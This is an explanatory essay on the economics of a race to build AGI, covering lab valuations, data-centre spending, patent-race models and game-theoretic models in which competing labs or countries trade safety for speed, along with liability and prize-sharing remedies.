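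### Whether investors expect one winner

The risk a lab will accept depends mainly on how much of its value comes from winning. The next table shows three beliefs about a lab with an even chance of winning, each of which implies a price of $1.5 trillion. Values are in trillions of dollars, and the last column gives the risk tolerance for raising the chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent.

| Belief | Prize | Stand-alone value | Price | Loss if the chance falls to 40% | Risk tolerance |
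|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab takes everything | 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 16.7% |
| The winner does better than the others | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 6.3% |
| The order of arrival makes no difference | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0% |

Price alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, but changes in price might. In a winner-take-all race, the values of all the competitors add up to the expected prize. If only Anthropic and OpenAI could win, that prize would be $2.75 trillion, and if Google and others had a combined 40 percent chance, it would be about $4.6 trillion. Anything that raised one lab's chance of winning would lower a competitor's, so good news for Anthropic should lower OpenAI's price.

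Both companies' valuations rose over the year. Their combined value grew from $1.23 trillion in February and March to $2.75 trillion in November, and Anthropic went from less than half of OpenAI's value to a fifth more than it. If the prize had been fixed, that shift should have cut OpenAI's valuation to about $560 billion. Instead it rose by 47 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the view that investors are betting on a single prize of known size. It doesn't refute winner-take-all, because investors may have more than doubled their estimate of the prize in the same months.

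Shorter episodes ought to be more informative because the total prize has less time to change. During the autumn, expectations for Anthropic fell from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and those for OpenAI fell from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) describes a broad downturn in AI shares, caused by worries about spending and about regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections. In October, news broke that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $20 billion lower than it had told investors, and AI stocks fell. If investors had mainly been betting on who would win, some of OpenAI's rivals should have gained. But many of the listed companies were OpenAI's suppliers, which lose when a big customer runs short of money.

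An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," but the listing could hurt OpenAI without changing which lab was likely to reach AGI. It gave investors another AI lab to buy, with more revenue and much smaller losses than OpenAI, and a public price to compare with OpenAI's. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) makes this case and adds that money buys better models, so a lab that raises less will fall behind. If Pejic is right, competition for funds becomes competition to reach AGI, and the two are very hard to separate in the data.

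The data on investors' expectations are poor. OpenAI has no daily share price. It set its price in October and, when demand proved weak, raised less money instead of lowering it, so the $1.25 trillion valuation partly reflects what the company hoped for. Anthropic has a daily price, but its listing covered only about 6 percent of its shares. Those shares rose by a third in one week after they joined a major share index, which obliges some funds to buy them regardless of their expectations, and after news of its models' results on encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

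Commentators disagree about what second place would be worth. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) quotes the Financial Times, which suspected that OpenAI dreads becoming "the Lyft to an Uber or the Pepsi to a Coca-Cola". Lyft has been worth roughly a twentieth as much as Uber, while PepsiCo, including its snack business, has been worth about two thirds as much as Coca-Cola. If the losing lab kept a twentieth of what the winner had, a lab with an even chance of winning would accept a cut of up to 15.3 percent in the chance of avoiding catastrophe to raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points. If the loser kept two thirds, the lab would accept a cut of up to 3.8 percent.

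Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* considers a winner-take-all market unlikely because most big investors will in effect own all the large AI companies. That doesn't follow, since one lab could take every customer no matter who owned the shares. But shared ownership does matter for risk. Coatue, Sequoia and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX all invested in Anthropic in May, and the Financial Times expected all three to join OpenAI's round. An investor with equal stakes in two labs gains nothing when one takes business from the other, but is still exposed to the risks they take to compete, and so should want both to slow down. Google also bought Anthropic shares in November, so it has a little less to lose if Anthropic beats it.

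The people who run the labs are in a different position from their shareholders. The listing made Anthropic's seven co-founders billionaires, and their new wealth depends on one company. They may also expect more from winning than shareholders do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). A lab that believes this has a strong reason to hurry, even if investors expect several labs to prosper.

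### The market's reaction to DeepSeek

In January 2025, investors reacted sharply to the sudden appearance of a strong competitor. On 20 January, DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model on many tests and cost far less to use. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost about $590 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered up to then.

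Investors seem to have worried less about who would reach AGI than about whether labs would go on needing so many chips. If they had seen the American labs as competitors for a single prize, the shares of companies with stakes in those labs should have fallen most. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer at the time, fell only about 2 percent, and Google's parent company about 4 percent. Meta, which gave its own models away, rose about 2 percent, and Apple, which mostly sells devices, rose about 3 percent. These gains also fit Graylin's view that cheap models move money from the sellers of AI to its users.

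The comparison is limited because AI was a small part of Microsoft's value, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a share price that could fall. Their next funding rounds are the closest substitute. In March 2025 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and at the end of that month OpenAI raised money at $300 billion, nearly twice its valuation of the previous October. DeepSeek's cheap and almost equally good model evidently didn't persuade investors that the leading labs had lost their value. They may have thought there was room for several labs, or that DeepSeek couldn't win. Nvidia's shares regained 9 percent the day after they fell.

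### Safe Superintelligence

Investing in Safe Superintelligence is the closest thing to a pure bet on the payoff from AGI. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in June 2024. It planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe AI system far more capable than people. Investors valued it at $5 billion that September and at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product or revenue, so a multiple of revenue can't explain the valuation.

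A small chance of a huge success can explain Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion valuation. In the earlier calculation, a lab that was certain to succeed and kept 10 percent of the value of the work it replaced would be worth $24.5 trillion today. Investors needed to give Safe Superintelligence only about one chance in 770 of becoming that lab. They may also have been paying for its researchers. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and, when that failed, hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. A team that a larger company would pay billions for has some value even without a product.

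The investment suggests that its backers thought a late starter could still succeed despite the leading labs' customers and revenue. That is consistent with a winner-take-all contest that is still open, but also with a market so large that many labs can share it and even a small share is worth $32 billion.

Sutskever and his co-founders argued that having no products would protect their safety work from short-term commercial pressure. It does remove the need to ship something every quarter, but if another lab won, the company would have almost nothing left except its staff and cash. Under the payoff formula, such a low stand-alone value puts the company's risk tolerance close to the maximum, unless its founders care about safety for reasons other than money.

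## Data centre spending and the economics of patent races

Share prices reflect what investors expect, but companies act on their own expectations when they build data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year, nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

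| Company | 2026 plan in January ($ billion) | 2026 plan in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (an estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Not all of this is for AI, and Amazon's figure includes warehouses. These four companies and Oracle have also committed more than $3 trillion for later years, mainly for leases, construction, energy and equipment, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), a brief that the Chinese financial site produced with AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, accounts for over $1 trillion of that, nearly eight times as much as a year before.

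Around 1980, economists worked out how much firms would spend to be first to an invention. Their models of *patent races* leave out catastrophes, but they show how the size of the prize affects investment.

### How a patent race works

In a patent race, firms compete to make an invention, and only the first to succeed gets a patent, which is worth a known sum. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which spending more raises a firm's *success rate*, or hazard, which is its chance of a breakthrough per unit of time, but cannot guarantee success by a given date. A success rate of 10 percent a year means an average wait of ten years. Beyond some point, each extra dollar raises the rate by less than the one before.

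The firms' success rates add up, so if two firms each have a rate of 10 percent a year, the average wait until one of them succeeds is five years. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total rate.

Loury's firms pay for all their research at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reformulation of Loury's model, have them pay every year until one of them succeeds. Leaving out any fixed cost at the start, a firm's place in a two-firm race then has a value of

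$$\frac{\text{own success rate} \times \text{prize} - \text{yearly spending}}{\text{discount rate} + \text{own success rate} + \text{rival's success rate}}$$

The numerator is the firm's expected net income per year while the race lasts. Dividing by the denominator converts this to a present value that accounts for both the delay and the chance that the race ends.

In the model in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985), each firm raises its success rate until the marginal cost of doing so equals the gain from a success. That gain is the prize minus the value of the firm's place in the race, which it gives up when the race ends.

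### Two labs and a $600 billion prize

Suppose a lab spending x billion dollars a year has a yearly success rate equal to the square root of 0.001x. Then $10 billion a year buys a rate of 10 percent, and $40 billion buys 20 percent. Suppose also that the discount rate is 5 percent.

With a prize of $600 billion, each of two labs spends about $46 billion a year in equilibrium. The breakthrough takes 2.3 years on average, and each lab's place in the race is worth $173 billion. If the labs could agree to maximise their combined profit, each would spend $10 billion a year. The breakthrough would then take five years on average, and each lab's place would be worth $200 billion.

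The two labs overspend because each ignores the loss its success would cause the other. A lab that succeeds wins $600 billion but gives up its place in the race, which was worth $173 billion, so it gains $427 billion. Its rival also loses a place worth $173 billion, so the two labs together gain only $254 billion. Firms in Loury's model overspend for the same reason, and too many may also enter the race.

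If the prize doubles to $1,200 billion, each lab spends about $172 billion a year, nearly four times as much. The gain from success nearly doubles, so each lab nearly doubles its success rate, and under the square-root rule doubling the rate costs four times as much. The race also ends sooner, after 1.2 years on average, so the labs' expected total spending only about doubles, from $213 billion to $415 billion. Cooperating labs would each raise their yearly spending from $10 billion to $22.5 billion.

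The near-quadrupling assumes that the success rate rises with the square root of spending, but nobody knows how the success rate for AGI depends on spending. If it rose with the cube root instead and the labs again started at $46 billion, doubling the prize would multiply their spending by about 2.7.

So far the losing lab has received nothing. The next table changes that, with amounts in billions of dollars.

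| Winner gets | Loser gets | Each lab's yearly spending | Spending that is best for both | Average wait while competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 46 | 10 | 2.3 years |
| 1,200 | 0 | 172 | 23 | 1.2 years |
| 1,200 | 600 | 61 | 36 | 2.0 years |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 16 | 49 | 4.0 years |

In the last three rows, AGI is worth $1,200 billion to the lab that builds it, but each lab's spending falls from $172 billion to $16 billion as second place becomes more valuable. In the last row, both labs would be better off if they both spent more, but each is willing to let the other pay for the breakthrough. An executive who believes AGI will be very valuable to everyone therefore has much less reason to spend than one who believes only the winner will benefit.

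Labs can spend more than would maximise their combined profit without spending too much for society, because customers also gain from an invention. In the first row, $46 billion a year from each lab would be the right amount for society if the total benefit were about $2,250 billion, nearly four times the prize. If labs keep only a tenth of the value they create, as in the earlier illustration, even racing labs would invest too little for society.

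That conclusion holds only if the worst possible outcome is wasted money. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) extends this work to a race that can end in disaster for every firm. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) finds that even without a disaster, competing firms may do their research too fast while taking too little risk. Risk here means the chance that a research project fails, so this isn't evidence that competing AI labs would be careful.

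### More rivals and up-front costs

Lee and Wilde disagree with Loury about how a firm responds to more competition. The next table uses the same square-root rule and a prize of $600 billion. In the last column, a lab pays once, at the start, and keeps the resulting success rate until the race ends.

| Number of labs | Yearly spending per lab, Lee and Wilde ($ billion) | One-off spending per lab, Loury ($ billion) |
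|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 74 |
| 3 | 60 | 64 |
| 4 | 67 | 54 |

When labs pay upfront, each additional rival lowers a lab's chance of recovering its money, so each lab spends less. When labs pay yearly, they stop paying once a rival wins. More competition then makes staying in the race less valuable, so a lab gains more by winning immediately and spends more to do so. In both cases, total spending rises with the number of labs.

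AI labs have both upfront and ongoing costs. The owner of a new data centre pays most of its cost before using it, while a lab can stop paying for researchers or short-term chip rentals. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, combines both kinds of cost in one model and finds no general answer to whether adding competitors raises or lowers each firm's spending. But in both of the original models, which treat the two costs separately, a larger prize makes every firm spend more.

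An outsider who doesn't know how quickly money buys progress can't infer the prize the companies expect from their spending, even if all of it went into a race. If four equal labs followed the Lee–Wilde rule in the example and each spent a quarter of $730 billion a year, the prize would be about $1 trillion. If a given success rate cost ten times as much, the same spending would imply a prize of about $3.1 trillion.

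### When firms give up or wait

In these early models, a firm that has done research for ten years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) drops that assumption and finds that a firm slightly behind may give up at once, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

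The follower in a patent race doesn't compete when it can't overtake the leader and the two firms can't both expect a profit from racing to the end. As both gain experience, the leader is first to reach the point where it can expect a profit from staying in, even against an active rival. The follower would still expect a loss at that point and would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower doesn't spend money getting to that point.

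The follower in a patent race has a reason to stay in if it could overtake the leader. It might do so by finishing an early stage of the research first, or by speeding up before the leader notices. Both seem possible in AI, because programmers' favourite model changes often and labs keep some of their best models private.

A larger prize can also keep a laggard in the race. Suppose that AGI requires two equally difficult breakthroughs, as in Grossman and Shapiro's model, and that each lab must pay $10 billion a year to stay in, on top of its research spending. One lab has made the first breakthrough. The other's cheapest way to catch up is to spend $20 billion a year in total for a 10 percent annual success rate, or $200 billion per expected breakthrough. If the prize is $600 billion, catching up is worth $149 billion, less than it costs, so the laggard quits. If the prize is $1,200 billion,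 catching up is worth $356 billion, so the laggard continues.

In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) find that in their main model the leader generally tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro also find that both firms speed up when a laggard draws level. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, an earlier paper whose model has no uncertainty about research, Harris and Vickers (1985) find that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. So a large prize is likely to produce the most spending when the competitors are close. A clear lead could reduce spending, though a leader may also speed up as it nears the finish.

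Uncertainty about the prize can make even close rivals wait, because a company that can't get its money back may want to learn more before it builds. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) models firms choosing when to start research towards a patent whose value rises and falls at random. If the interest rate is 5 percent and the patent's value has no upward trend, a lone firm in this model waits until the project is worth 1.9 times its cost when the value varies by 20 percent a year, and 3.3 times when it varies by 40 percent.

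In one of Weeds's equilibria, competition ends this patience because one firm starts early to get ahead. In the other, both firms wait even longer than a lone firm would, because starting would set off a race. Weeds compares the waiting firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints for the finish. The big technology companies, whose spending rose 84 percent in a year, are clearly not waiting. They may see less reason to wait because a data centre that isn't needed for AGI can still serve other customers.

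### What executives say about spending too little

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a September 2025 podcast interview that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) were possible in three years but Meta had built on a five-year timeline, the company would be out of position for what he expects to be the most important technology in history. He also thought an AI bubble was "quite possible", while planning to spend $600 billion in the United States through 2028 (Molla, *Zuckerberg*).

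His argument works even if an early arrival is unlikely. Suppose that building too soon wastes $200 billion and building too late costs Meta $2 trillion. Building early is then worthwhile if the chance of an early arrival is above 9 percent. If being late would cost $10 trillion, a 2 percent chance is enough. A large enough estimate of the loss from being late can justify almost any data centre this way.

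Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, had made a similar case in July 2024, when he told analysts that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically higher than overinvesting", according to the NZ Herald. Alphabet had just spent $13 billion in a quarter, almost double what it spent a year earlier. It plans to spend about $50 billion a quarter in 2026.

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and a major backer of OpenAI, estimated at a conference in Riyadh in October 2024 that artificial superintelligence would take about $9 trillion of capital. He considered this reasonable because superintelligence might bring in $4 trillion a year in profit.

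The three arguments depend on different parts of the payoff. Son's is about the total return, which many companies could share. Zuckerberg and Pichai worry about falling behind, which is closer to the reasoning of a patent race. But neither said that second place would be worth nothing, and a company can lose a great deal by being late even to a market with room for several. They were also justifying heavy spending to their shareholders, so they had an incentive to make caution sound dangerous.

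### Whether present demand explains the spending

A company whose customers want more computing than it has will build more, whatever it thinks about AGI. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said Google's cloud revenue had grown 82 percent in a year because of strong demand for AI. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) also found AI demand "hot" in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion that month, which Fitzgerald attributed to late deliveries of capacity from other companies rather than a lack of customers.

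This is good evidence that the new data centres will be used, but current revenue is still small compared with the investment. Google's cloud business took in about $13.6 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and growth of 82 percent raised that quarterly figure to nearly $25 billion. The increase amounts to about $45 billion a year, while Google plans to invest about $200 billion in 2026. Some of the new equipment will serve its search engine and YouTube, and all of it should last for years. Even so, Google is building partly for customers it expects to have later.

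Some of the cloud companies' current customers are themselves in the race, and OpenAI pays many of its bills with investors' money. When such a lab rents chips to train its next model, the cloud company can truthfully report strong demand, but that demand depends on what the lab's investors expect from AI. Those investors often include the cloud companies. Graylin reports that stakes in private AI companies produced nearly 60 percent of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in the first quarter of 2026.

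Meta is a better test because it gets nearly all its revenue from advertising and has far fewer outside customers for its computing. Better AI helps it choose which posts and advertisements to show, so part of its $135 to $145 billion in spending serves an ordinary commercial purpose. But Zuckerberg justified the pace of building by when superintelligence might arrive, not by a shortage of computing for advertisements. Present demand probably explains much of the spending by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but less of Meta's.

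A fall in demand would make it easier to tell whether companies are building data centres to serve paying customers or to be first. Companies building for customers should cut their plans, while those trying to be first should keep building for as long as they can raise the money.

### How debt and long contracts change the risks

The patent race models assume firms pay for their own research. When a lab borrows, limited liability means its lenders bear part of the loss if it fails. Suppose a lab owns a data centre and owes $80 billion. If it rents the centre out, the income is worth $110 billion for certain. If it uses the centre to train a model, it has a 25 percent chance of ending up with $300 billion and a 75 percent chance of ending up with $20 billion.

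| Use of the data centre | Expected total ($ billion) | Owners' part | Lenders' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent it out | 110 | 30 | 80 |
| Train a model | 90 | 55 | 35 |

Training is the worse choice overall, so the owners would rent the centre out if they had no debt. But the debt makes training better for them, because they keep everything above $80 billion if it succeeds and the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails.

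Lenders know that debt can encourage owners to take risks, so they can demand a higher interest rate, ask for a guarantee from a richer company, or limit how the data centre is used as a condition of the loan. Limits work best, because a higher interest rate leaves the owners with less to lose. Debt encourages risk mainly where lenders can't observe or control what the lab does. Training a new model is a hard case for lenders because an outsider can't easily judge its chance of success.

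A long contract for computing works much like a loan when the lab has to keep paying whether or not its models succeed. In November 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Its annualized revenue was then around $20 billion. If OpenAI failed, its shareholders would lose their investment, and its suppliers would lose the payments they expected and have to find other customers for the computing.

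Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceX at 90 days' notice, so it is committed to less than $4 billion at any time. The contract therefore gives it little of the protection from losses that a large debt would.

Long contracts also make it cheaper to hurry. In the earlier example, a lab with a prize of 100 and no stand-alone value would accept only half as much catastrophe risk if it had to pay 5 to speed up. If the lab has already signed a contract for the chips and can't cancel it or resell them, it owes the 5 at either speed, so it will again accept a risk of up to 16.7 percent.

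These effects are strongest for labs with large obligations and little income. Google and Meta earn enough from advertising to cover big losses, so their shareholders would bear most of the cost of a failed project. Managers may also be more careful than shareholders would like, because they could lose their jobs in a bankruptcy. A lab that has trouble paying its bills may have to move chips from training to products that bring in money now, which would slow its research but could also reduce its safety work.

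## Models of an AGI race in which a catastrophe hits everyone

The loser of a patent race loses only the money it spent on research, but in a race to AGI the winner's mistakes could kill the losers too. In several researchers' models of such a race, sensible competitors can end up taking risks that all of them would rather avoid. The models differ on whether adding competitors increases the risk and whether fear of a catastrophe slows anyone down.

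### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk, because only the winner builds an AI.

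A team gets 1 if it builds an AI that works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team builds an AI that works, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, which is the loss it feels when someone else wins. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

This scale leaves out the absolute size of the prize. What remains is the prize as a fraction of everything the winner ends up with:

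$$\text{enmity} = \frac{\text{prize}}{\text{prize} + \text{stand-alone value}}$$

Enmity can come from losing money as well as from hatred. A lab with a prize of 100 and a stand-alone value of 200 has an enmity of one third. If its prize were 1,000, its enmity would be 0.83.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start at full safety. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent, which raises its expected payoff by 0.01. But it would also cause a disaster in 1 percent of its wins, and since it wins about half the time, this lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams make the cut. As they become less safe, winning is worth less because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. They stop at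 a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss from another one-point cut would both be 0.005. Each team is as likely to win as it was at the start, but the chance of disaster is now 50 percent.

In general, when teams know nothing about capabilities, each chooses

$$\text{safety} = \frac{\text{maximum capability}}{\text{enmity} \times \text{number of teams}}$$

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Two labs with a prize of 100 and a stand-alone value of 200 would take no risk at all. If the prize were 1,000, they would run a 40 percent risk of disaster.

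Adding teams increases the danger because each team has less reason to avoid shortcuts. It wins less often, so its own shortcuts are less likely to cause a disaster, but a shortcut still adds just as much to its chance of winning. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 80 percent.

Information can also increase the danger. The next table gives the chance of disaster when the maximum capability is 1.

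| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak will seldom win, so it has little to lose by cutting safety. Slightly stronger teams then have to cut safety too to stay ahead.

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on how close the runner-up is. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so that a team values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's at 0.5. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety level to 0.3, which would give it a 30 percent chance of a payoff of 1. Letting the leader win gives the runner-up a 60 percent chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is worth the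 same. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by overtaking it.

The risk isn't always higher when teams know their rivals' capabilities than when they know only their own, as the rows with an enmity of 0.5 show. It is higher when capability matters more. If the maximum capability is 2, two teams with an enmity of 1 run a risk of 33 percent when each knows only its own capability and 42 percent when everything is public. Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the maximum is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five.

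The finding about information is a poor argument for secrecy between labs, because the teams in the model choose once and can't react to each other. Armstrong and colleagues also accept that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms respond to each other over time and find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slow pace.

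### The critical number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety work makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

They also find that firms expect to gain from the achievement of AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect to lose. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

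A simplified race with invented numbers shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose the prize for winning is worth 100 to each firm, and each firm also has a stand-alone value of 100, which a catastrophe would destroy. The risk of catastrophe equals the share of resources the winner puts into speed. The discount rate is 5 percent, and a firm that put all its resources into speed would reach AGI at a rate of 5 percent a year. In the last column of the table, every firm has four times the resources.

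| Firms | Risk of catastrophe | What each firm expects to gain when someone reaches AGI | Risk with four times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 55 | 18.3% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 14 | 22.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 25.9% | −7 | 26.7% |
| 5 | 26.7% | −12 | 27.8% |

With three firms, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, and the winner's AGI has a 75 percent chance of being safe. Each firm's share of the prize is therefore worth 25, which exactly offsets the 25 percent risk of losing its stand-alone value. With five firms, the share is worth about 15 and the risk costs about 27, so all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out would still face the risk from the other four and would have no chance of the prize.

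Extra resources lower the risk when there are fewer than three firms and raise it when there are more than three. This is because the winner gives up its place in the race, as in a patent race. With two firms, that place has positive value because AGI is good for each of them on average. Extra resources bring AGI closer and make the place more valuable, so a firm gains less by winning at once and puts a larger share into safety. With five firms, a place in the race has negative value. Extra resources bring the expected harm closer, so each firm gains more by winning at once and puts a larger share into speed.

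Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal at their critical number. Because of it, proposals to make AI safer by restricting computing power could backfire in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so they can afford both safety and new capabilities.

The critical number does not show how dangerous a race is. If the prize in the simplified race rises from 100 to 1,000 and the stand-alone value stays at 100, the critical number rises from 3 to 12, because the larger prize makes the race more attractive to firms. But the risk with three firms also rises, from 25 to 42 percent.

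Mattias Polborn, another of the three economists, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two competitors can be the worst case and that adding more makes them less reckless. In that model, every developer puts its technology to use, and the most reckless one determines the risk for all. Developers with looser restrictions have stronger technology and so a better chance of winning. If those chances are proportional to strength, loosening restrictions by 1 percent raises a developer's chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points against one equal rival, but by only 0.16 points against four. The harm from a catastrophe hardly changes with the number of rivals, so developers with more rivals have less reason to loosen their restrictions.

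Polborn's result depends on the assumption that a reckless developer is dangerous even if it loses the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a losing team does no damage, which is why each team takes more risk when there are more teams. Polborn's assumption may be closer to the present, since AI labs already run powerful models at the same time, while Armstrong and colleagues' would fit an AGI that ended the race as soon as it arrived. Gan finds that if each additional lab adds its own danger, labs may put less of their compute into capability research as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

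### How a shared loss drops out of the decision

In the models so far, a competitor that takes more care makes a catastrophe less likely at least some of the time. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, removes even that reason for care. Two players, which Tan takes to be the United States and China, each decide whether to deploy AGI first. The leader pays the cost of deployment, *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The payoffs are

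$$\text{leading} = (1-S)\,\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$\text{following} = S\,\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

Both contain the same expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*. Subtracting one payoff from the other removes it, and the advantage of leading is

$$(1-2S)\,\pi V - I$$

The severity of the catastrophe does not affect this comparison. Suppose that AGI is worth 1,000, costs 100 to deploy and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and that the follower gets none of its value.

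| Loss in a catastrophe | Leading | Following | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | −200 | 700 |
| 10,000 | −1,300 | −2,000 | 700 |
| 100,000 | −19,300 | −20,000 | 700 |

The value of AGI still matters. With these numbers, leading beats following once AGI is worth more than 125. But if a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000, the leader can expect to gain only if AGI is worth more than 2,625. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A loss ten times as large would raise the top of the region to 25,125 and leave the bottom at 125.

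The conclusion isn't inevitable, because it compares only leading with following, and someone deploys AGI in either case. If neither player deployed, each would get zero instead of losing 1,300. A player confident that its rival would wait should therefore wait too. In the suicide region, the players race because they fear each other, so a credible promise to wait could be enough to stop them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* supports this, since Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk of disaster rules out racing for ever. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so it can't treat their behaviour as fixed.

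The comparison also leaves out the safety gained from research while the players wait. Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer with more research time, but calculates the payoffs for leading and following using the chance that AGI is safe on the same date. If both players waited until that chance had risen from 80 to 90 percent, the leader's expected loss would fall from 1,300 to 200.

The loss cancels out completely only if both players are equally careful. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 2,000 from leading and 3,000 from following, so the advantage of leading rises from 700 to 1,700. Tan calls the extra 1,000 a "saviour premium". It grows with the loss from a catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AGI may be the most eager to build it first, provided they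 trust themselves more than their rivals. A player that thought its rival safer by the same margin would rather follow.

For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", an AI disaster small enough to survive, would slow the race. If the disaster only convinces people that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, the advantage of leading stays the same, or grows for a player that considers itself safer. A warning shot could still help by persuading governments to change the payoffs.

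### Liability, deposits and sharing

One way to change the leader's incentives is to penalize it if its AGI causes a catastrophe. The follower wouldn't owe the penalty, so it doesn't cancel out. In the example, the leader has a 20 percent chance of owing the penalty, so any penalty above 3,500 would outweigh the advantage of 700.

To eliminate the whole suicide region, the penalty has to deter deployment at every value of AGI up to 2,625. This requires a penalty of 10,000, which equals one player's full loss from the catastrophe. If the follower gets nothing, the formula in Tan's 2025 paper gives a necessary penalty of zero. That must be a mistake, because the region still exists without a penalty.

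A revised version, with a new title, corrects this and raises the target to twice the loss from the catastrophe, or 20,000 in the example, because the leader should also count the harm to the other player. The new abstract emphasizes that the region widens as the potential loss grows, and it presents liability and sharing the prize as complementary remedies. It no longer opens with the puzzle of why the United States and China are speeding up when investment theory predicts delay.

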